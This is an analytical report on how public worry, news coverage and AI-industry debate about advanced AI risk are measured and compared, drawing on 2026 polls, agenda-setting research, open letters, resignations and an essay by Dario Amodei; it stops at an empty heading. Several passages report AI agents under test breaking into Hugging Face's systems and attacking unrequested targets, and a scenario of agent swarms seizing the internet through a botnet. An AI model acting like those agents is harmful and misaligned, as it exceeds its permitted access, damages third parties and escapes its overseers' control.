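# Public and media attention to AI risk compared with discussion inside the AI industry

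## How public worry, news coverage and industry debate are measured

Advanced AI risk is the possibility that highly capable artificial intelligence causes large-scale harm, either because people lose control of it or because someone uses it to cause a catastrophe. Its most severe form is extinction risk, the possibility that AI leads to the death of all humans. Some of the people who build these systems talk publicly about the dangers of their own products, which is unusual for an industry. A common complaint is that hardly anyone outside the industry is listening. This is hard to check, partly because "attention to AI risk" covers several quantities that need not rise or fall together.

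Concern is how worried people say they are about a risk in surveys. Gallup, the American polling company, measures it by asking workers whether they worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete. Saad (2026) discusses this question in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*. Issue salience is how high people rank an issue among all those that compete for their attention or vote. Somebody can be seriously worried about AI and still vote based on grocery prices. Media attention is how much news coverage a subject gets, measured as a number of stories or as a share of all stories. The intensity of industry debate is how much, and how openly, people in the AI industry discuss the dangers of what they make. The part outsiders can see is industry self-criticism, which means public statements by AI companies, their leaders or their staff that their own technology is dangerous.

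Comparing different measures of concern can suggest a gap where there is none. Suppose every engineer at an AI company and every voter in a town would tell a pollster that AI is "very worrying". The engineers talk about it over lunch because AI is their job, while the voters say inflation when asked to name the country's biggest problem. Anyone who compares the engineers' conversations with the voters' answer will conclude that the public does not share the industry's fears, although the two groups are equally concerned.

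### What surveys can ask

Surveys of concern nearly always use prompted questions, which name the risk or issue, rather than open questions, which let people name their own. The choice can greatly affect the results. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a poll after the 2008 US presidential election that asked which one issue had mattered most to people's vote. Among respondents who heard a list of five issues, 58% chose the economy and 8% gave an answer that was not on the list. Among those who heard no list, 35% named the economy and 43% gave an answer that was not one of the five.

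More people will choose AI from a pollster's list than would have brought it up themselves, and few will mention it if the list leaves it out. Wording matters too. In a 2002 poll, 34% said that President Bush should focus on foreign policy rather than domestic policy; when the pollsters replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism", 52% chose it. Responses to "AI" and "losing control of AI" could easily differ as much. Question order also affects the results, because people who have just answered prompted questions on a subject are much more likely to mention it in an open question. For this reason, Pew Research Center generally puts open questions about national problems near the start. A long survey about AI that ends by asking for the nation's biggest problem will overstate how many people consider it to be AI.

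Pollsters have three usual ways of measuring salience. The oldest is the open "most important problem" question, which George Gallup developed in the 1930s. In July, Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 American adults by telephone, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Staff then sort the answers into nearly fifty categories. People may name more than one problem, so the July percentages add up to 133. Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, a table it keeps up to date, has a line for "Advancement of computers/technology" and another for "Unemployment/Jobs" but none for AI, so an answer that AI will take everyone's work might be counted under either. Since 1% of 1,200 people is twelve people, small movements at the bottom of such a table mean very little.

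There is a deeper objection to the question, which Wlezien (2003) sets out in *On the Salience of Political Issues*. It mixes up how important an issue is to somebody with how much of a problem it is at the moment. His model makes the difference plain. Person *i* gives each issue *j* a weight *b*, which is its importance, and the weights add up to 1. The person also wants some state of affairs *S* and sees an actual one, *Q*; the distance between them is the size of the problem. In its simplest form, the answer to the survey question is the issue for which the product of the two is largest:

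$$\text{MIP}_i = \max_j \; b_{ij}\,|S_{ij}-Q_j|$$

In an invented example, a voter gives AI safety a weight of 0.3 and prices a weight of 0.2, so AI safety matters more to her. But she thinks AI is going fairly well (a distance of 2) and prices are very bad (a distance of 5). Multiplying weight by distance gives AI safety a score of 0.6 and prices a score of 1.0, so she names prices as the most important problem. If prices then improve to a distance of 2, their score drops to 0.4 and she names AI safety, although her views on AI have not changed. In Gallup data for 1973 to 2000, Wlezien found that mentions of the economy rose when economic indicators worsened, as the model predicts. Replacing "problem" with "issue" in the question does not help much. In *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, Jennings and Wlezien (2011) found that answers still mostly follow how bad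 things are, and concluded that a good measure of importance "remains elusive". This is a serious limitation when the subject is a catastrophe that has not happened, because people can care about it a lot and still not see a problem today.

The traditional wording also restricts people to this country and the present. In *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011) suspected that this hides global and future problems. They tested the idea in September 2009 on 906 members of an online panel, each of whom answered one of four open questions, assigned at random. With the traditional wording, 1% named global warming or the environment. The share rose to 7% when the question was about the world instead of the country, to 14% when it was about the world in the future, and to 25% when it was about the most serious future problem "if nothing is done to stop it". Mentions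 of the economy and unemployment fell from 49% with the first wording to 10% with the last. In a telephone survey two months later, mentions of the environment rose similarly, from 2% to 21%.

The risks of advanced AI are also global and mostly in the future, so the traditional question probably measures concern about them poorly. The longest wording prompts people to name large future threats, but naming one does not show that a person would give anything up to prevent it. In the telephone survey, 76% wanted the federal government to put "a great deal" or "a lot" of effort into such problems, but the question did not mention any sacrifice this would require.

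A second way to measure salience is to have people pick the top issue or issues from a list, as YouGov does in *Most important issues facing the US*. The list has the advantage of forcing a choice, but the results depend on which issues it includes. Small changes in procedure also make results hard to compare over time. Until June 2025, YouGov first had people rate the importance of each issue and then choose among those they had rated equally, so a trend line that crosses that date combines two different measurements.

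The remaining method is to have people rate each issue separately, so many issues can score high at once. Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026), a set of charts on national problems, reports that 73% of Americans called the affordability of health care "a very big problem" in April 2026. In the same month, 3% of Gallup's respondents named healthcare in answer to the open question. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reported Gallup's figures on voters' priorities in October, with healthcare among the top three, so the gap does not come simply from using two polling companies. Someone could use respectable data to show that Americans care enormously about healthcare or hardly at all, and the same is true of AI.

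It takes little effort to rate an issue as very important, so a high rating may not mean that the issue counts for more when people choose a candidate. In *New Measures of Issue Salience*, Niemi and Bartels looked for that extra weight in a 1979 pilot survey and the 1980 National Election Study. They tried several question formats and ways of coding the answers, and did not find it.

### Counting news stories

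Media attention looks easier, because stories are things that one can count. But a count and a share can move in opposite directions. Imagine a newspaper that publishes 10,000 stories a month and, over a year, takes a much greater interest in AI:

| | First month | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Stories about AI | 100 | 400 |
| AI stories that mention extinction | 10 | 20 |
| Mentions as a share of AI stories | 10% | 5% |
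| Mentions as a share of all stories | 0.1% | 0.2% |

A newspaper can double the number of stories it publishes about extinction risk while their share of its AI coverage halves, because its stories about other AI topics, such as chatbots and share prices, have grown faster. Both measures are accurate, but the count is the better guide to how often a regular reader meets the warning, while the share shows how the mix of topics in AI coverage has changed. The same thing can happen in polls. Wlezien points out that people name more problems in some years than in others, so an issue's share of all answers can fall even when just as many people name it.

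Simple counts also give a front-page lead the same weight as a paragraph on page 19. McCombs and Shaw dealt with this in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* by separating major items from minor ones. They classed a television story as major if it ran for at least 45 seconds or was among the first three in the broadcast. They classified newspaper stories by headline width, position and how much of the story was about politics.

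"The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media," published by Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw in 1972, is the starting point for research on agenda-setting, the influence of news coverage on which issues people think important, as distinct from what they think about them. During the 1968 presidential campaign, McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not yet firmly decided how to vote, and asked them to name the key issues regardless of what politicians were saying. Over roughly the same weeks, they collected political news from the nine sources that supplied nearly all of it to the town: four local newspapers, the *New York Times*, *Time*, *Newsweek* and the evening news on NBC and CBS. They sorted the voters' answers and the news into the same 15 categories and compared how much emphasis each category received. The correlation between the two was +.967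 for major news items and +.979 for minor ones, where +1 would be a perfect match.

McCombs and Shaw themselves wrote that these high correlations do not prove that the news sets the public's agenda. The study covers one town at one time. It compares voters as a group with the media as a group, so it cannot show that the people who saw more stories about an issue were the ones who named it. The tables list only five main issues, and a high correlation is more likely to occur by chance with so few points. The correlations could also have arisen because voters and journalists were reacting to the same events, or because editors were giving readers what they already cared about.

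The two researchers replied to the first objection that hardly any voters see a national campaign except through the news. They replied to the second that journalists and audiences usually disagree about what is newsworthy, and that none of the nine sources came from Chapel Hill. They also checked whether voters absorbed only the news about their own side. In 18 of 24 comparisons, the issues named by the 45 respondents who leaned towards a candidate matched the news as a whole better than the news about their own candidate or party.

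The reply about events applies only partly to AI. Many people have used a chatbot or seen one replace a colleague, and they can form a view of that without the news. But nobody has first-hand experience of extinction, so the news, along with films, friends and social media, is close to the only source of information about that risk, and the case for an agenda-setting effect is stronger. Such an effect doesn't require a conspiracy, because a media agenda, as McCombs later stressed, is the sum of countless daily decisions by many journalists and their supervisors. He also noted that researchers commonly measure the public's agenda with some version of Gallup's open question, so this research has the same faults as that question.

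The amount of coverage a subject gets is separate from how the coverage frames it. A text frames a subject by emphasising one aspect of it, which affects what kind of problem it appears to be. A journalist can turn one company's report on a dangerous model into a story about national security, a race between rivals or whether to buy the shares, and a reader of the shares story may never learn that lives were at stake. Agenda-setting research has widened from the prominence of issues to the attributes that coverage gives them, as Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) describe in *Agenda-Setting Research*. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want to mobilise the public over AI, tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about jobs and children instead of extinction.

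### Industry debate has no unit

Public worry can be measured by polling people and news coverage by counting stories, but the debate inside the AI industry has no comparable unit to count. It takes place in meetings, internal messages, research papers, podcasts, online forums and resignation letters, and most of it never becomes public. It is also unclear who belongs to the industry, since an academic with a company grant or an employee of a safety nonprofit might count. Nor is there a sensible way to weigh a chief executive's essay against a hundred posts by junior engineers.

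Researchers use indirect measures of discussion inside the AI industry. Signatures on open letters, such as the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk of 2023, are easy to count and show support for a specific text. But the total depends on whom the organisers approached, people with very different views can sign a short text, and someone who didn't sign may have disagreed, been cautious or not seen the request. Unlike signatures, essays give reasons and degrees of confidence, but they come mostly from leaders and people who like writing, so they are a poor sample of staff views. Companies regularly publish safety reports with new models, which lets researchers compare the same section from one model to the next. However, a longer chapter on loss of control may reflect a new company policy or legal advice more than a change in what people there believe.

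Of the four measures, expert surveys are the most like a public poll. Pollsters can ask AI researchers and ordinary adults the same question, which makes surveys the only one of the four that allows a direct comparison of how concerned the two groups are. Their samples may be skewed, because people who publish conference papers are easier to find than company employees, and people with strong feelings about AI risk may be more likely to reply. All four measures also share a problem with the newspaper table. The industry has grown enormously, so the number of warnings can rise while the share of people in the industry who give them falls.

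Warnings about advanced AI reached the general news around 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* and the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. An open letter on AI safety research followed in January 2015. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made AI a leading story. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. The Statement on AI Risk and then an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England followed that year. Despite this coverage, Trippenbach and colleagues found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout, and that searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press was reporting on suicides linked to chatbots. In July 2026 reporters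 had an actual incident to cover when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

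## How worried the public is, and where AI ranks among its priorities

Most Americans worry about AI, and about a third see a high risk that it will lead to human extinction. Few of them treat it as a top priority when they vote. AI climbed quickly among voters' priorities in 2026, but it started low and still ranked well behind the economy in November's congressional midterm elections.

### What people fear

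The most detailed figures come from a poll of 2,545 American adults by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and the research company Ipsos, conducted on October 9–13, 2026. It asked how high the risk was of each of several possible consequences of the growth of AI. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. The share was 65% for AI eliminating many jobs, 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, 54% for greater economic inequality, and 33%, the lowest, for human extinction.

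Respondents thought the benefits were much less likely. Only 13% saw a big chance of AI creating many new jobs, and 20% saw a big chance of it making people more productive. The most commonly expected benefit was easier everyday tasks, at 34%, which is about the same as the share of Americans who saw a high risk of AI ending the human race.

The extinction figure is hard to interpret because "high risk" is ambiguous. It can mean that extinction will probably happen, or that the danger is too great to accept even at low odds. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could reasonably call it a high risk. The Argument, an online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3 and asked about likelihood instead. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI.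 Since the two polls differ in wording and sample, the gap between 27% and 33% is not evidence that this fear grew over the summer.

More people worry about AI getting out of control than about extinction. Most of the 2,051 adults CBS News and YouGov surveyed on September 16–18 worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried about people using the models to harm others, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). "Harm" can mean anything from a chatbot giving someone dangerous advice to a catastrophe, which is probably why a majority worry about it when only a third see a high risk of extinction.

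A week later, the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults about the speed of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said it was too fast, about a quarter said the pace was right, and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. That is weaker evidence of worry than it seems, because few people would probably call human control unimportant, and the question included no tradeoff.

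Very few people in the CBS survey thought AI development should stop completely, and most thought the United States needed to develop AI faster than China. In the AP-NORC poll, however, slightly under half rated competition with China as a highly important aim for government policy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. These results are compatible, since a person can want America to stay ahead and still care more about other things. Quoting only the CBS result would overstate the public's enthusiasm for a race.

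People also worry less when the questions are more personal. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reported that 53% feared AI could put someone in their own household out of work. The ABC poll found a similar difference within a single sample, with 57% saying AI was bad for society and 49% saying it was bad for them personally.

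### Whether worry is growing

Worry about AI seems to have grown over the past year, though some survey questions show this much more clearly than others. In March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026). A joint survey by Gallup and Bentley University found that attitudes to AI had improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults (Gallup, 2026).

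Pew Research Center (2026) recorded hardly any change. In June, 52% of 3,488 adults said the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, compared with 50% a year earlier. A difference of two points could easily be chance. But the question is rather insensitive, because Pew lets people answer that they are equally concerned and excited, as 37% did, and someone can become much more concerned over a year and still give the same answer.

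These Quinnipiac and Pew surveys came before the break-in at Hugging Face in July and before heads of AI companies called for slower development in September. The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from two pollsters who asked about the speed of AI development in almost the same words. YouGov (2026) found that 65% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly at the start of June, and AP-NORC found 64% in late September.

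The polls show no sign of a sudden jump, but a summer of alarming news may still have had some effect. About 12% of YouGov's respondents gave none of the three main answers, compared with about 1% of AP-NORC's, so the pollsters probably treated undecided people differently, which could hide a modest shift. Many people who already thought the technology was moving too fast may also have become more worried about it.

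### Party and age

Democrats are generally more worried than Republicans, though the gap varies a lot. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. The figures were 68% and 55% for the loss of people's ability to make their own decisions. The gap was widest on economic inequality, at 66% and 36%, probably more because the parties disagree about inequality in general than because of AI.

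The two polls suggest that Democrats and Republicans moved apart over the summer on whether AI is moving too quickly. In YouGov's poll, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought it was, a gap of 5 points. In AP-NORC's, the figures were 76% and 54%, a gap of 22 points. President Trump opposed calls to slow AI development and called warnings about it a "hoax", so Republicans may have followed his lead. But the two polls used different panels, and CBS News found in mid-September that views on AI did not closely follow party. Only repeated polls by the same company could show whether Republicans changed their minds.

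Neither party has much of an advantage on AI. In the ABC poll, 26% trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 19% trusted the Republicans more, and 49% trusted neither. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% said that neither party could do a good job.

Polls differ on whether younger or older people are more worried about AI. In the ABC poll, 65% of adults under 30 said that AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. AP-NORC also found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. But in YouGov's poll, adults under 45 were more likely than older adults to think AI's pace was about right (28% compared with 18%). Reuters found that fear of job losses in the household was about equally common across ages, sexes and levels of education.

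### Where AI ranks

Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters in the autumn how important each of 16 issues was to their vote in the midterms. The economy came first, with 84% calling it very important. AI came 11th, at 44%, just behind abortion (46%) and gun policy (45%) and slightly ahead of environment and climate policy (41%). AI ranked 9th among voters who preferred Democratic candidates (54%) and 12th among those who preferred Republicans (34%).

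Most voters seem to give this rating freely. The 16 percentages add up to 823, so the average voter rated about eight issues very important. The rating is therefore a weak sign that an issue is a priority, and more than half of voters did not give it to AI.

Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that AI came 29th of 39 on a longer list of issues used by Blue Rose Research, David Shor's polling company. This is nearly the same as Pew's result, because AI is roughly 70% to 75% of the way down both lists. Blue Rose also found that AI had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue, and had overtaken guns, climate change and abortion. Gizmodo puts this in its subheading, but an issue can rank above those three and still be 29th. Few people thought about AI a year ago, so it also had more room to rise than the economy did.

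Far fewer voters pick AI when they can choose only a few issues. In The Argument's poll, 6% put it in their top two. Almost no one names it without being given a list. In Gallup's open question about the country's most important problem, "Advancement of computers/technology" got no more than 1% in any month from January to July 2026, and less than 0.5% in July.

The highest figure comes from the November elections. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, based on interviews with thousands of people on Election Day and in the weeks before it. However, this figure combines concern about AI with concern about data centers, the large buildings full of computers that AI runs on. A voter who is angry about what a new data center will do to her town's water supply adds to the total even if she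 has never thought about AI getting out of control. CBS News also found that people who expected AI to do more harm than good tended to oppose a data center in their community, so worry about the technology probably explains part of the result, though the exit poll doesn't show how much.

In the AP Voter Poll, a separate survey of the same electorate, about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten chose the state of democracy (PBS News, *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues*, 2026). That leaves about three in ten voters for all other issues combined.

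### Why the figures are compatible

These results look contradictory mainly because the pollsters set people different tasks:

| Poll (2026) | What people did | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| CBS News, November | Said whether AI data centers were a major factor in their vote | Over half |
| Pew Research Center, autumn | Rated 16 issues one at a time | 44% "very important" |
| Jain, May–June | Chose their top two issues | 6% |
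| Gallup, July | Named the country's most important problem without a list | Under 0.5% |

One person can contribute to all four results without contradicting herself. A voter might think AI is dangerous and call it very important, along with seven other issues. Her opposition to a planned data center might partly decide her vote. But if she had to choose two issues, she might pick the cost of living and healthcare, and if Gallup asked her to name the country's biggest problem, she might say the government. CBS News and Pew would count her among the people who care about AI, but The Argument and Gallup would not.

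The dates and samples differ too. The Argument polled registered voters in early summer, Gallup polled all adults, and CBS News reached only people who voted. If AI was rising as fast as Blue Rose found, some of the difference between 6% and 44% could be a real increase. But the format must account for most of it, because other issues shrink just as much between a rating and an open question:

| Issue | "Very important" to vote (Pew Research Center) | Named as most important problem (Gallup, July) |
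|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 68% | 4% |
| Education | 62% | 2% |
| Immigration | 59% | 12% |
| Violent crime | 52% | 2% |
| Abortion | 46% | 1% |
| Gun policy | 45% | Under 0.5% |
| AI | 44% | Under 0.5% |
| Environment and climate | 41% | 1% |

AI's results are almost the same as gun policy's. Hardly anyone names guns, abortion or the climate as the country's most important problem, yet all three have shaped American elections for decades. A figure near zero in Gallup's table is therefore poor evidence that an issue does not matter in politics, though it does show that the issue is not what comes to mind first.

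Wlezien criticized the "most important problem" question for mixing up how much people care about an issue with how badly they think things are going. Pew's ratings seem to have the same fault. Before the 2022 midterms, when Joe Biden was president, 92% of Republican voters and 65% of Democratic voters called the economy very important to their vote. In 2026, under Trump, the figures were 82% and 88%. The Democratic figure probably rose because Democrats thought the economy was doing badly and blamed the party in power, not because the economy had come to matter more to them.

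The party gap on AI may have a similar cause. In the ABC poll, 80% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Some Democrats who call AI very important to their vote may be expressing dissatisfaction with Trump's policy more than greater fear of the technology. If so, AI could rank lower among their priorities under a government they trusted, even if they feared AI just as much.

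### Fear of extinction and voters' priorities

The Argument's poll asked the same people about extinction and about their priorities, and voters who thought AI was likely to wipe out humanity were hardly more inclined than other voters to make it a priority. Of all voters, 27% thought extinction from AI likely, and 25% thought so but did not put AI in their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and also put AI in their top two. Since 6% of all voters put AI in their top two, the expected overlap would be 27% of 6%, or 1.6%, if the two answers were unrelated.

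These percentages are small and rounded, and the true overlap could be as high as 3%. Even then, only about one in nine of the voters who think extinction likely would have put AI in their top two priorities. About two-thirds of the voters who prioritise AI do not consider extinction likely, so many of them seem to be concerned about something else, perhaps jobs.

Jain's title claims that a quarter of voters think AI could end humanity "and don't care", but the poll shows only that these voters seldom rank AI among their top two issues. That is surprising, but someone whose top two are inflation and healthcare may still put AI third, and Pew's 44% suggests that many voters care about it to some degree.

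### What congressional staff expected

Senior congressional staff did not expect AI to matter much in the midterms. In April 2026, Punchbowl News, an outlet that covers Congress, asked them which three issues would matter most to Americans in deciding how to vote. Inflation and the cost of living were named by 93% of staffers, and AI and data centers by 6%. The AI figure was similar for Democratic staff (7%) and Republican staff (5%).

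This 6% is the share of staffers who predicted that voters in general would rank AI among their top three issues. It matches the 6% of voters who put AI in their own top two only by coincidence. If every staffer had correctly predicted that AI would miss the top three, the figure would have been 0%, so a low number doesn't show that the staff were out of touch. Pew's list and the AP Voter Poll both confirm that they were right about the ranking.

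They were badly wrong about voting rights and the protection of democracy. Only 5% expected it to be among the top three issues, but it was the second most common choice in the AP Voter Poll. Senior staff can evidently miss an issue that matters to much of the electorate. Punchbowl's question also didn't let them predict that an issue would be a major factor without being one of the top three, which is roughly what happened with data centers.

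### Other countries

Worry about AI extends well beyond the United States, but people in richer countries are generally gloomier about it. The British research company Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. GZERO Media (2026) reported in June that just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalry between the great powers. Common fears included job losses, misuse by bad actors and the loss of human control, and many people described scenarios in which AI "takes control".

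A third is a much higher share than AI gets in American polls that limit people to a few issues, probably in part because of how the question was worded. Yeager and colleagues had found that people name many more global problems when a question points them to the future, and Public First asked about the next five years. It also asked about concerns in general, so people did not have to weigh AI as directly against food prices as they would when deciding how to vote.

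The United States and Canada had the most negative balance of opinion on whether AI would make society better or worse, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Nigerians were the most hopeful, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. Asian countries did not share a common view, since the survey also covered Japan and Singapore, which are advanced economies, a group that was generally more pessimistic.

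GZERO Media links pessimism in rich countries to fears about white-collar and entry-level jobs, and optimism elsewhere to hopes of economic growth. This is plausible, but countries such as Nigeria also have much younger populations, and comparing national averages cannot separate the effect of age from that of economic hopes. Optimistic people may also have fears. A Nigerian student, for example, may expect AI to do the country a lot of good and still be afraid of what happens if it gets out of control.

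Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) reports that people in 107 countries most often named the economy, work, governance and safety as the most important problem facing their own country. Politics came first in the United States and only eight other countries, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026). Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people in each country between March and October 2025, so the results predate the events that made AI such a prominent subject in 2026.

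## What people in the AI industry say about its risks, and why they say it publicly

Since 2023, people who build AI have warned publicly that it could kill everyone, and in 2026 some of them began asking for ways to slow it down. But AI researchers as a group are more optimistic about AI than the public, according to the surveys that come closest to comparing the two. The strongest warnings come from a smaller group, many of whom work or used to work at Anthropic.

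### Two letters

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field. The organisers checked signers' work email addresses and published only names that met a certain standard, so the list shows that prominent people agreed but doesn't show how many ordinary employees did. Signing committed no one to any action, and a chief executive who signed could still approve a larger model.

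The Center for AI Safety reported that over 50,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a moratorium on superintelligence (AI that far surpasses humans), but the heads of the leading AI companies did not.

Employees of those companies published "Pacing the Frontier" on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. They argue that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. No company or country wants to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together, so the signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers do not ask any company to slow down now. They also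 do not mention extinction.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, thought the open letter was far too mild. The signers begin by writing that AI could help create a much better future but that this is "not guaranteed". Soares compared them to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge has a 2–20% or a 90% chance of collapsing, and who begin their joint statement by praising the commute. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI as thezvi, agrees in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the wording is soft, but replies that a blunter text would have lost signatures.

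That is probably true, which makes the letter weak evidence of what any signer fears. In comments beside their signatures or on social media, Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race", his colleague Dean Ball wrote that he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, and another OpenAI employee looked forward to "a thousand beautiful futures" with artificial superintelligences.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so it was not a revolt against management. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that his company had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

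### How much of the staff signed

On the evening of the launch Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, compared the number of signers with the number of employees on LinkedIn. thezvi reprints his figures:

| Company | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

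These shares are rough. Anthropic later gave its headcount as about 5,300, which barely changes its share. Google's share is less reliable. The headcount of 10,219 is far too low for the whole company and presumably covers only DeepMind, its AI laboratory, but the signers include people from other parts of Google, such as a security officer in its cloud business. Google's true share is therefore probably lower.

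About 96% of employees had not signed by that evening, but they may not have disagreed with the letter, and more names arrived within hours. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), on the code-sharing site GitHub, includes a copy of the list saved on launch day, when it had 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. If almost a quarter of signers preferred to hide their names on a letter that asked for so little, others may have preferred not to sign at all.

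Anthropic accounts for 533 of the 1,134 signers, or 47%, although it is about half the size of OpenAI. Meta accounts for 62. thezvi notes that SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, is the one conspicuous absence. The signers include a recruiter and a salesman, but senior scientists are heavily overrepresented. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, as did Anthropic's chief executive and several of its founders. Senior people may be more worried, they may have less to fear from their employers, or the organisers may have approached them first.

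### Resignations

Jacob Coxon of Anthropic was one of the signers. He resigned on September 8 after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast quantities of data. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". According to The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), he thought Anthropic's efforts were genuine but did not believe any company could responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

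Others had left with similar warnings, including Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 (NDTV, *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World*, 2026). Coxon's departure was different because important staff who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with him, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that looks for weaknesses in the company's safety methods, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance above 10% within the next decade and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping a superintelligence under control.

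Hubinger gave the 10% figure as his personal view in a post quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, although the Korea Times' summary attributes it to Anthropic. He also wrote that the risk from present models was low. Anthropic made the same judgement in its official August assessment, though with less confidence than before, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Hubinger's 10% figure is consistent with that assessment because he was worried about future systems and the company was assessing existing ones.

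Coxon also claimed that executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press and express fear in private. Outsiders cannot check this, though Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Coxon did not think this was true of the whole industry, and wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really taken in what was at stake.

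Three days later, Joe Benton wrote that he had left a safety team at Anthropic to hold AI companies accountable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026). Many safety researchers he knew felt trapped because less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped, but they might help do enormous harm if they continued.

Researchers also leave for reasons that have little to do with extinction. Alex Turner resigned from Google DeepMind over a Pentagon contract that he said lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. A few resignations among some 26,000 employees can't show what the typical employee thinks. Thousands of people with much the same information stayed, although Hubinger's case shows that someone can be afraid and still stay.

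### Amodei's essay

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his own call for a slowdown, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on September 12 (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of agents went after targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that misbehaved in a similar way could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

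Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have. AI companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevents such agreements. Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to slow down and promised to admit outside evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026).

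Amodei says he did not support the proposals for a pause in 2023 because researchers would have had little to do with the extra time. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, and he compares trying to make AI safe by studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two could teach researchers a lot now, because today's models do misbehave in interesting ways.

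Amodei's argument is plausible, but it means that the right time to slow down comes only once models are dangerous enough to study. He also proposes a milder change than "slow down" might suggest, writing that companies would keep training models and that progress would still seem fast.

### The share prospectus

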